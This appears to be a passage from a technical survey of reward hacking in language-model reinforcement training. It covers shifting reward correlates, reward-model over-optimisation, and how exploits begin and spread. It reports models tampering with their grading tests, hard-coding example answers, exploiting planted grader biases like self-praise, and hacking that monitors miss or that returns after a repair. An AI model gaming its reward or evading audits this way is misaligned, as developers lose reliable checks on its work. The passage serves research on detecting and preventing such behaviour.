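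To check this, they swapped the cues. Search-like cues on the maths problems, where the model hadn't improved, again produced no shortcut. Programming cues on the factual questions, where it had improved a great deal, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. So learning the task isn't enough, and the cue apparently also has to suggest the tool. The role of competence is plausible but not established, because there were only two tasks and the model learned only one. If it is correct, a cue can be harmless until the model becomes good at the task it accompanies, so a clean audit before that point is weak evidence that the cue will remain harmless afterwards.

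The effect also depended on how strongly the "answer" cue was linked to the search task. The researchers varied the share of examples with the cue that belonged to that task. At 80%, the cue still raised searches by 11.7 points on DeepMath and 8.4 on GSM8K, but at 70% the effect was zero on both. An auditor who examined only the training data would probably have flagged the cue at both levels, although the trained model relied on it only at 80%. The exact threshold is uncertain because each condition had a single training run, and even the 50% run, where the cue carried no information, showed a difference of 2.1 points on DeepMath. The researchers don't claim that the threshold holds for other cues or for longer training.

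Penalizing unnecessary tool calls also suppressed the shortcut. A second language model classified each call as necessary or unnecessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. After training with this penalty, the effect of all three cues was within 0.3 points of zero.

A confounder in the tasks and a change in the state distribution can occur together. When the model runs a search, the results become part of its context and affect everything it writes afterwards. Before training, it searched in about 0.1% of the GSM8K problems that carried the web-index label, so an auditor who collected states from that checkpoint would have seen almost no maths rollouts containing search results. After training, two in five rollouts on the labelled problems contained them. A confounder in the search results, such as a site whose pages happen to accompany correct answers, would have been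 very hard to detect in the first audit but could affect a large share of the rollouts in the second.

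## How the link between the reward and the intended outcome shifts during training

A feature that accompanies good answers at one checkpoint can accompany bad ones later, even if the tasks and the grading stay the same. Suppose that a language model answers a fixed set of questions and that a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An auditor sorts the answers from two checkpoints by length and finds the following (invented) shares:

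| Type of answer | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Long and right | 40% | 45% |
| Long and wrong | 10% | 45% |
| Short and right | 10% | 8% |
| Short and wrong | 40% | 2% |

The correlation between two yes-or-no features is the product of the two "matching" shares minus the product of the two "mismatched" ones, divided by the square root of the four totals multiplied together. At the early checkpoint, the correlation between length and correctness is

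(0.40 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.10) / √(0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50) = +0.6,

and at the later one it is

(0.45 × 0.02 − 0.45 × 0.08) / √(0.90 × 0.10 × 0.53 × 0.47) ≈ −0.18.

Early on, 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones are right. Later, 50% of long answers and 80% of short ones are right. This could happen if long answers first helped with hard questions, training reinforced them, and the policy then began giving long answers to nearly every question, including ones it can't solve. Only the easiest questions would still get short answers.

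Length here is a *reward correlate*, a feature of rollouts that correlates with high reward under a given policy. An auditor who reused a fixed test set of early answers would measure +0.6 every time. The shift would also be hard to see in the reward curve, because the share of right answers rises only from 50% to 53%.

### Answer length in real training runs

Most parts of this example have been observed in real models, though not in one run. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes length as a strong correlate of reasoning ability, but notes that models tend to write excessively long answers to problems they can't solve. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), which compares methods for shortening the reasoning of the model Qwen3-8B, wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones on all three datasets.

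Difficulty could explain that result, since hard problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. *Re²* (2026) controls for this by sampling 128 answers to each problem, and longer answers were less accurate even among answers to the same problem. The proposed explanation is that a bad start makes the model write more without reaching the right answer. In most wrong answers, the first 20% of the text had already significantly lowered the model's chance of finishing correctly.

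*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that reinforcement training also lengthened answers to questions that the model already answered correctly every time. Words that signal further reasoning became more common on both easy and hard questions. The paper suggests that practice on hard questions makes the policy more likely to produce these words in general, and that they then trigger more reasoning wherever they appear.

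In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), right answers became shorter during training while wrong answers became longer. This is the closest match to the constructed example, but the reward included a length term designed to have that effect. The paper also points out that when the model learns to solve a hard problem, a fairly long answer moves from the wrong group to the right one. An auditor who compares each group's average length across checkpoints is therefore partly comparing different problems.

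The direction of the change also varies. Median answer length fell during training for the two models in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), whereas the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, had reported rising lengths. The trend in one run therefore doesn't reliably predict the trend in the next.

### Learned reward models and over-optimisation

The grader in the example checks whether an answer is right. Nobody can write such a check for a good summary or a helpful reply, so developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer. In the usual formulation, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

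P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)))),

where *R* is the score the reward model has to learn. The policy then trains to maximise this score. The score is a *proxy reward*, as opposed to the true reward, which measures the outcome the designers intend. Gaining a high proxy reward without achieving that outcome is called reward hacking.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of how the reward and the intended outcome diverge during training. Because human judgements are expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the larger model. When they trained a policy against one of these proxies, the true reward first rose and then fell,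 while the proxy reward kept rising.

They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the true reward in reinforcement training followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log *d* = α/β − 1. The formula returns to zero, the true reward of the untrained policy, at log *d* = α/β, which is about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak.

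Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward then partly selects for lucky noise, but each extra point of proxy reward still brings an expected

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. The true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy's moving beyond the kind of answers on which the reward model trained. Their illustration is length: if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, including at lengths where more text no longer helps. They also describe a case where length never helped. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so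 length accompanies quality without causing it, and training on the proxy produces longer answers that are no better.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements stood in for the true reward. Correcting the training objective for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. An auditor who finds that a policy no longer exploits length therefore can't conclude that its reward has become reliable.

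The other extension concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the policy may use. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't gain much, however good the data. A policy that may move far can still improve only by choosing among answers about which the comparisons contain information. In their experiments, they increased *M* from 600 to 300,000, which raises √log *M* by only 40%. The formula fitted the peak true reward very well (*R*² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model), although log *M* without the square root did almost as well (0.990). They selected and reweighted answers from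 a fixed model instead of training a policy, so it remains uncertain how well the rule describes reinforcement training. If it does hold there, collecting more data at the start will postpone the peak only slowly.

### Why a reward model fitted to one policy fails on the next

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the problem would remain even with unlimited data. As the data grow, a reward model fitted to the first policy's answers converges to the best fit for that policy, which is generally not the best fit once the policy has changed.

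Suppose a very crude reward model, fitted to the long and short answers in the table, can detect only whether an answer is long and adds a bonus *b* if it is. People compare a right answer with a wrong one and always choose the right one. Among the early pairs that differ in length, the long answer is right in 16 of 17, so the best fit is *b* = log 16 ≈ 2.8. Among the later pairs that differ in length, the long answer is right in only one of five, so the best fit is *b* = log ¼ ≈ −1.4. A million more comparisons of early answers would only make the estimate of 2.8 more precise.

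In general terms, let θ° be the best reward-model parameters for the first policy's answers and θ* the best for the current policy π. By the definition of "best", the expected error on the current policy's answers satisfies

*L*π(θ°) ≥ *L*π(θ*).

The argument has two premises. The first is *misspecification*, meaning that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. The crude model above is misspecified because it can't detect whether an answer is right. If it could, the fit to the early answers would also work for the later ones. The second is *covariate shift*, meaning that the policy's answers change while people's judgement of any given pair stays the same. Both premises are realistic for language models. But the inequality doesn't determine the size of the loss, which could be small for a flexible reward model.

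The proposed correction keeps the old comparisons but weights each pair by the probability that the current policy would produce both answers, divided by the probability that the first policy would. In the example, a pair with a long right answer and a short wrong one gets the weight (45/40) × (2/40) ≈ 0.056, and a pair with a long wrong answer and a short right one gets (45/10) × (8/10) = 3.6. These weights change the early ratio of 16 to 1 into 0.9 to 3.6, or 1 to 4, and the best fit becomes −1.4, the correct value for the current policy.

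Such weights vary enormously for whole texts, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001, which reduces even a weight of *e*¹⁰⁰ to about 1.1. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also changed the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, by using the policy at the latest retraining as the reference instead of the original policy.

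In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, three rounds of the correction raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. However, a separate comparison with one run per method suggests that much of the gain came from the new KL reference. Ordinary training scored 59.6%, the new reference alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. The 4.2-point difference between the last two isn't much larger than the variation between runs in the main experiment. The argument about inconsistency doesn't depend on the correction's success, but these results are only weak evidence of how much the inconsistency reduces performance in practice.

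### Using advantages to predict the true reward

An auditor would like to know whether the next training steps will raise the true reward or lower it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive an approximate answer from the advantage, here an answer's reward minus the policy's average on the same prompt. An answer has a proxy advantage *A*ₚ and a true advantage *A*ₜ, depending on which reward one uses. The derivation has three steps:

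1. Assume that a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by 1 + η*A*ₚ, where η is a small step size.
2. The average true reward then changes by η times the average of *A*ₚ multiplied by the true reward.
3. Proxy advantages average zero on every prompt, so one can subtract the average true reward without changing the result. The change is therefore η times the average of *A*ₚ × *A*ₜ.

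This average is the inner product of the proxy and true advantages. Training on the proxy should raise the true reward when the inner product is positive and lower it when it is negative. If a proxy gives 1 to every long answer and 0 to every short one, and the shares in the table hold for each prompt, the inner product is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50 = +0.15 at the early checkpoint and 0.45 − 0.90 × 0.53 ≈ −0.03 at the later one. The same proxy would therefore first produce more right answers and then fewer.

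Ye and Benton tracked a scaled version of this quantity, the correlation between the two advantages, while training Qwen3-8B to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for the human expert by grading the stories in detail, and its score was the true reward. The proxy reward came from graders based on Qwen3-8B. The correlation fell during training, generally faster for graders that were easier to exploit.

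In one experiment, the grader learned only to predict the expert's numerical scores. It started from about 20,000 graded stories, and each later round added about 10,000 fresh ones from the current policy. Every update sharply raised the correlation, yet the policy over-optimised the grader within 200 steps in every round. A second grader, trained on the same amount of data, also learned to reproduce the expert's written reasoning and was much more robust. With this grader, the policy improved as much as it had when trained directly on the expert's scores. An auditor therefore can't infer from a high correlation straight after an update how long it will last.

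Gao and colleagues had earlier estimated that replacing the reward model *k* times during training would raise the final true reward by β*d* log *k*, provided that α and β stayed the same in every round. Ye and Benton's experiments with graders that followed written rubrics cast some doubt on that condition. After 350 steps of training, even newly revised graders generally didn't reach the correlation that graders had at the start, and the expert's score hardly rose after the first revision.

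The sign of the correlation doesn't reliably predict whether the expert's score will rise or fall. In some later rounds, the correlation was positive but the score fell. One likely reason is that step 1 assumes each answer's probability changes independently, but in a neural network, reinforcing one story also changes the probability of others. A clean estimate of the correlation also took on the order of a thousand graded samples. The study covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and used a language model as the expert, which simplifies real human judgement.

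*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline by looking only at the sign of each advantage, which largely determines whether training makes an answer more or less probable. In ordinary training on summaries, the proxy's sign was wrong for a growing share of answers as training went on, and the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers fell towards 50%, the level expected from guessing. When training gave less weight to answers whose sign a small change in the reward model could flip, the share of wrong signs stayed substantially lower.

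### When a wrong reward does no harm

All this might suggest that every disagreement between the proxy and the true reward is a defect the auditor should count. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors make no difference and that others even help. They study a simplified policy that answers a single prompt and trains on exact averages instead of samples. In the simplest case, each answer *y* has its own adjustable score, and training changes that score at the rate

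π(*y*) × *A*ₚ(*y*),

the answer's probability times its proxy advantage. An error therefore matters little if the policy almost never gives the answer. It also generally does no harm if it concerns a poor answer whose proxy reward, though wrong, is below the policy's average, because training will make that answer less probable anyway.

An error in the proxy reward can help training when it lowers the reward of a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79%. The average reward is −0.62, so the advantages of the best and the mediocre answer are 1.62 and 1.42. Each answer's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's score therefore rises more than 17 times as fast, and the policy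 can come to give that answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best answer is very rare, and training nearly stalls. If the proxy wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, its advantage would be slightly negative and the policy would move towards the best answer directly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

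They found a similar effect when they trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts with two formatting constraints. They compared a partial-credit reward, which gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, with an all-or-nothing reward, which gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. But in some cases with a similarly large initial gap, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

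A count of reward errors doesn't measure harm, because whether an error is harmful depends on the policy. An audit of reward errors therefore also depends on the checkpoint. An error on a very rare answer does no harm while the answer stays rare. Shang and colleagues' guarantee that such errors are harmless holds only for a limited training time, and the maximum initial probability it allows for the answer shrinks exponentially as that time grows. Errors on poor answers whose proxy reward is below the policy's average are safer. In the paper's simplified setting, that average never falls, so an answer that starts below it stays below it.

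Shang and colleagues also tried to use the theory to build a better test of reward models. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer highest. Their version doesn't penalise a mistake if the reward model scores the rejected answers below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked how well both measures, taken on the initial policy, predicted the gain in true reward. The new measure usually predicted it better, but the correlation was still below 0.4, so even an evaluation that takes the starting policy into account only weakly predicts the result of training.

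## When exploits appear in the course of training

Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers an error in the reward only while the answer favoured by the error stays rare, so an auditor needs to know how long that will last. This matters most for an *exploit*, a specific way of hacking the reward, such as passing a faulty test without solving the problem. A policy may use an exploit so rarely that an audit misses it, then use it in most rollouts a hundred training steps later.

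### How a clean audit can precede a takeover

Suppose a checkpoint uses an exploit in 1 of 10,000 rollouts, and an auditor inspects 1,000 rollouts. The probability that none of them contains the exploit is

(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.90.

For a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, the auditor would need about 30,000 rollouts.

Now suppose that each training step multiplies the exploit's odds by 1.1. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so they start at 1/9,999 and reach 1 when half of all rollouts contain the exploit. The number of steps this takes is

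log 9,999 / log 1.1 ≈ 97.

The constant factor has some basis in theory. In their derivation, Ye and Benton assumed that a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by 1 + η times its advantage. If the exploit earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0 and η is 0.1, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of about 1.1 at every step, however common the exploit already is.

| Training steps after the audit | Share of rollouts with the exploit | Chance that a new audit of 1,000 rollouts finds none |
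|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.07% | 51% |
| 40 | 0.45% | 1% |
| 60 | 3% | practically 0 |
| 80 | 17% | practically 0 |
| 97 | 51% | practically 0 |
| 120 | 90% | practically 0 |

The exploit stays below half a percent for the first 40 steps, but later needs only 46 steps to go from 10% to 90%.

An audit that finds no exploit in 1,000 rollouts still shows, with 95% confidence, that the exploit's frequency is below 0.3%. Starting from 0.3%, the exploit would reach half of all rollouts in 61 steps if its odds grew by a factor of 1.1 per step, but in only 26 steps if they grew by a factor of 1.25. How long the audit result stays useful therefore depends on the growth factor, which a single audit doesn't measure.

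This simple model leaves out chance discovery. Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy produces it by chance. In a run with 256 rollouts per step, an exploit that occurs in 1 in 10,000 rollouts would take about 40 steps on average to first appear. But one run in twenty would produce it within about two steps, and one in twenty would still not have produced it after 117.

The model also treats all prompts alike. An average of 1 in 10,000 could mean that the policy uses the exploit in 1% of rollouts on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others. At the same growth rate, the exploit would appear in about half of the rollouts on those few prompts after only 48 steps, while its overall frequency was still about 0.5%. Further growth would depend on how readily the exploit spread to other prompts.

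Finally, the exploit competes with honest strategies. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that draws a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a share *q* of the group earns 1 and the rest earns 0, each successful rollout has an advantage of

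√((1 − *q*)/*q*).

This is 3.9 with one success among 16 rollouts, 0.26 with 15 and zero with 16. Training therefore strongly reinforces a lone exploit on a problem that the policy otherwise fails, but barely reinforces the same exploit on a problem that the policy nearly always solves. The growth factor depends on how often the policy solves the problem honestly, which changes during training.

### Whether the starting rate predicts onset

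If the simple model were right, an auditor could measure an exploit's frequency before training and calculate its *onset*, the step at which it passes a stated frequency. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides some evidence for this from small experiments with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and part of its reward depended on a word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run rewarded a different word. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the average factor by which the word's odds grew per step.

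| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps to reach 50% | Implied growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 1.07 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 1.14 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 1.13 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 1.26 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 1.25 |

More common words took over sooner, but the growth factor isn't constant and is lowest for the rarest word. Chance discovery probably explains much of this, because with 128 rollouts per step the model would at first have produced "Tuesday" only about once every five steps. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe and that rare ones just take longer. However, the starting rates are rough. The three lowest match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so the true rate for "Tuesday" could easily be several times higher or lower.

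Other experiments in the same post show that the starting rate can't be the whole explanation. Here the model wrote short texts under explicit formatting rules, and the hidden reward was always for the word "silver". What varied was how the visible part of the reward scored the rules:

- When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn anything, which it almost never managed, "silver" reached half of the rollouts at step 38.
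- With only the easiest rule in force, which the model satisfied from the start, it took 47 steps.
- With seven rules and partial credit, so that the model could keep improving, it took 77.

Prime Intellect argues that the hidden reward has the most influence when the visible one no longer distinguishes between rollouts, either because all of them succeed or because all of them fail. The researchers also tried a rule against words containing "v", which excludes "silver". This made the hacking worse, apparently because the rule was so hard to follow that the model could gain little visible reward. The post reports no repeated runs for these comparisons, so a small difference, such as 47 versus 51 steps, could be due to chance.

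A much larger set of experiments does include repeats. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems, with more than 19.3 million rollouts, using versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the loophole was that the policy could influence the test that graded its own program. In the other 20, it was that the grader also accepted programs that passed only the examples printed in the problem. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack.

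The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. One policy hacked more often than another before training but took substantially longer to reach 50%. The onset for the same starting policy also varied widely across training recipes, which differed in learning rate, problem order and number of rollouts per problem. More rollouts per problem could make the onset earlier, as expected if discovery is partly luck. Starting with the easiest problems could also make it earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for the end, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with the exploit.

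Rerunning a recipe with a new random seed also changed the onset. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times on the 4-billion-parameter model, and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The average error was 23.5%, and it was 45% for a recipe that left the most hackable problems until last. So an auditor who knows the recipe and has watched five complete runs of it can still be far off in predicting the median onset of the next five.

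### Simulating a run before it happens

SimHack is a simulator that tries to improve on the simple model by including chance discovery, differences between prompts and competition from honest solutions. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that a rollout is correct, hacks or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities, computes their advantages as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities. One part of the update strengthens or weakens tendencies that have already developed, and another lets a hack on one problem make hacks on other problems more likely. SimHack learns the size of these effects from real runs, then simulates a new recipe many times to get a range of possible onsets.

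Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict the median onset of hacking for the eight recipes on the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error of the five real runs. The simulator also ranked the recipes fairly well by how early they would hack, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual onsets, against 0.67 for the real runs. The researchers then used it to choose four new problem orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones.

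The average error makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, has an error of exactly zero for both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset. In such cases, Deng and colleagues record the last training step instead. Without this recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

A more serious limitation is that the simulator requires earlier runs on the same problems with the same loophole, and a detector for the hack. To estimate the starting probabilities for the main loophole, the researchers drew 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 problems, about a million in total, or a thousand times the size of the audit in the simple model. Both models also belong to one family. The method is useful for comparing recipes when the exploit is already known, but it can't warn of an exploit that nobody has labelled.

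An early audit of the second loophole could easily have focused on the wrong behaviour. At first, most programs that passed only the printed examples were ordinary failed attempts, and very few had the example answers hard-coded. Hard-coding eventually dominated training, but an auditor who ranked problems by their frequency at the first checkpoint would have put it near the bottom.

### Which biases a policy exploits early

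In those runs, a program either passed a set of tests or didn't. When another language model grades the answers, its biases become possible exploits, and it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better answers or a better match to the bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by planting a bias of their own. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. The first grades an answer against a list of criteria. The second checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, such as praise of itself. The training reward is

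first judge's score + α × *b*,

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers record both parts separately, so they can see which one is driving an increase. The first judge may have biases as well, so its score is only a reference for quality.

They define onset as the point when the gap between the training reward and the first judge's score exceeds one threshold and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature exceeds another. Any particular thresholds would be arbitrary, so they try 12 pairs and take the most common result as the onset, with the earliest and latest results as an interval around it.

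The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench), with four kinds of bias: towards certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations:

| Planted bias | Tasks | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
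| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| Certain format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |

The odds ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to success, and a ratio below 1 means it is more typical of unsuccessful answers. Biases with a low odds ratio generally appeared late in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature of successful answers spreads with them because training reinforces both together, whereas a feature that mostly accompanies unsuccessful answers has to spread despite the pressure toward success.

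This is one of the more useful findings for a confound auditor because it links an ordinary correlation in early rollouts to what the policy will exploit later. However, it rests on only six runs, and the order isn't perfect, since the bias with the highest odds ratio came third. How common a feature is at the start may also matter. Wang and colleagues think the two remaining combinations, blessing phrases on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, never led to hacking because the features were too rare in those settings. If so, longer training might still have led to hacking.

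Self-praise hacking began late, so an audit that stopped early would have missed it. An auditor who tested for all four biases at step 60 would have found no hacking in any run. A second test at step 400 would have found hacking in three or four runs, depending on the thresholds, but none involving self-praise on either set of tasks. By the end of training, the model with the self-praise bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench itself, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without a planted bias.

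After onset, hacking became much more common within 100 steps in five of the six runs. In the sixth, the format bias took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. That is a growth factor of roughly 1.004 per step, whereas a factor of 1.1 would have needed only six steps. The format bias probably spread more slowly because the format is harder to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce it, the model succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. Changing α between 0.3 and 1.0 made almost no difference to how fast hacking spread.

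Wang and colleagues also tested whether monitors could find the onset without seeing the two parts of the reward. Two monitors that judged the model's reasoning at each step in isolation raised no alarm in three of the six runs. A language-model agent that compared early rollouts with late ones, then searched for the point of change, found the onset in all six. The best version's estimates fell outside the reference intervals by a total of only 11 steps. Many of these biases are hard to spot in a single answer. For example, a pleasant closing phrase looks harmless on its own, and the bias becomes visible only when many answers are compared and nearly all of them have one.

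### Warning signs while hacking is still rare

Ideally, an auditor would learn about an exploit before the policy uses it often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) look for early signs of exploits in what a model can work out about its own reward. They trained the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on problems whose incomplete tests allowed three kinds of exploit. They used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to measure whether the programs worked.

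At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of programs, all of which passed the faulty tests but failed the complete ones. They asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and, if so, how. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score, named after the initials of the paper's title, is the share of programs on which the model scored at least 4 for all three answers. Because the programs never change, a rise in the score comes from a change in the model, though the score measures only what the model can recognise, not what it does.

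Of the three abilities, judging correctness passed the researchers' threshold first, at about step 27, followed by predicting the tests at step 47 and explaining the exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as hacking in at least 25% of rollouts in two consecutive evaluations, began at step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 at step 124, 40 steps earlier. The 0.35 threshold is descriptive, although the researchers report the same ordering for nearby values.

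To find out whether the score adds anything to simply counting hacks, they sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures. The table gives the hacking rate 20 steps later:

| PRIME score now | Hacking now under 5% | Hacking now 5–15% | Hacking now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of rollouts varied widely in how much they hacked later in training. Those with a high score went on to hack more than low-scoring checkpoints that already hacked in 15–30% of rollouts.

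This is good evidence that the score adds information beyond the current hacking rate, though probably less than the table suggests. The comparison doesn't control for the training step. Both the score and the hacking rate rise over time, so some high-scoring checkpoints may hack more 20 steps later just because they come later in the run. A fair comparison would be with a forecast based on both the hacking rate and the step number. The score also requires sample programs for the exploits in question, so, like SimHack, it depends on knowing what to look for.

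Reading the model's reasoning was less effective than asking it directly, because about a third of the exploit explanations it gave when questioned didn't appear in the reasoning it wrote during training. Early exploits may come with no such explanation. When researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, trained a model on examples of exploits, 35 of the 56 exploits at one early checkpoint came with no word like "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. The model seemed to have found them by accident, and only later checkpoints exploited the tests in a way that looked deliberate.

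EleutherAI tried to measure very rare exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that pointed towards an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, this method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, far below the true rate of about 3 in 10,000. The trend of the estimates over the first few checkpoints correctly separated the exploits that later became common from those that didn't in all 16 cases. But most of the comparison was between a model trained on exploits and models that weren't, the training was supervised rather than reinforcement learning, and EleutherAI calls the result inconclusive.

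### Exploits that recede and return

The models so far assume that hacking, once it starts to grow, keeps growing. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, describe runs in which it first declined. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with about 4 billion and 3 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. The models had access to the code that tested their programs, but no prompt encouraged them to change it. Training went through three phases:

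1. **Steps 0–10.** Many rollouts tampered with the tests, but usually failed, because the models wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass.
2. **Steps 10–25.** Since tampering earned little, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded.
3. **From about step 25.** Tampering returned in a form that worked, with tests that no longer checked anything, and it soon dominated.

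The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. At the end of training, Phi-4-mini-instruct hacked in 99.9% of test rollouts and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in 78.9%.

Two audits could be more misleading here than one, because an auditor who tested at steps 5 and 20 would have seen tampering fall and might reasonably have concluded that training was removing it. An auditor who counted only successful hacks would have seen little at either checkpoint. Deng and colleagues count failed attempts as hacks, while Beigi and colleagues require that the program pass the faulty tests, so the two groups could report quite different starting points for hacking in the same run.

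Wu and Tang argue that tampering returned because honest work earned too little reward. To test this, they limited how many correct rollouts could influence each training step. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and made tampering return earlier. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved fewer and did return. This agrees with Prime Intellect's results on task difficulty and with the GRPO formula, which gives an exploit the smallest advantage when most of the group already succeeds.

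One of Wu and Tang's measures remained more reliable during training than the hacking rate. They identified a direction in the models' internal activations that distinguishes sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences about doing a job properly. The direction was nearly identical before and after training (cosine similarity of at least 0.99), so a probe built on the starting model still worked on later checkpoints. The probe's readings rose together with hacking, so it is useful for detecting an exploit in progress, but Wu and Tang don't show that it gives advance warning.

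Hacking can also return after a repair. Beigi and colleagues copied their model at about step 180, when it hacked in 40% of rollouts, and continued training the copies under different rewards. When they closed two of the three kinds of exploit, the model moved to the third. Within 60 steps it was using that exploit in 49% to 61% of rollouts, depending on which kind was left open. An auditor who tested only for the closed exploits would have concluded that the repair had worked.

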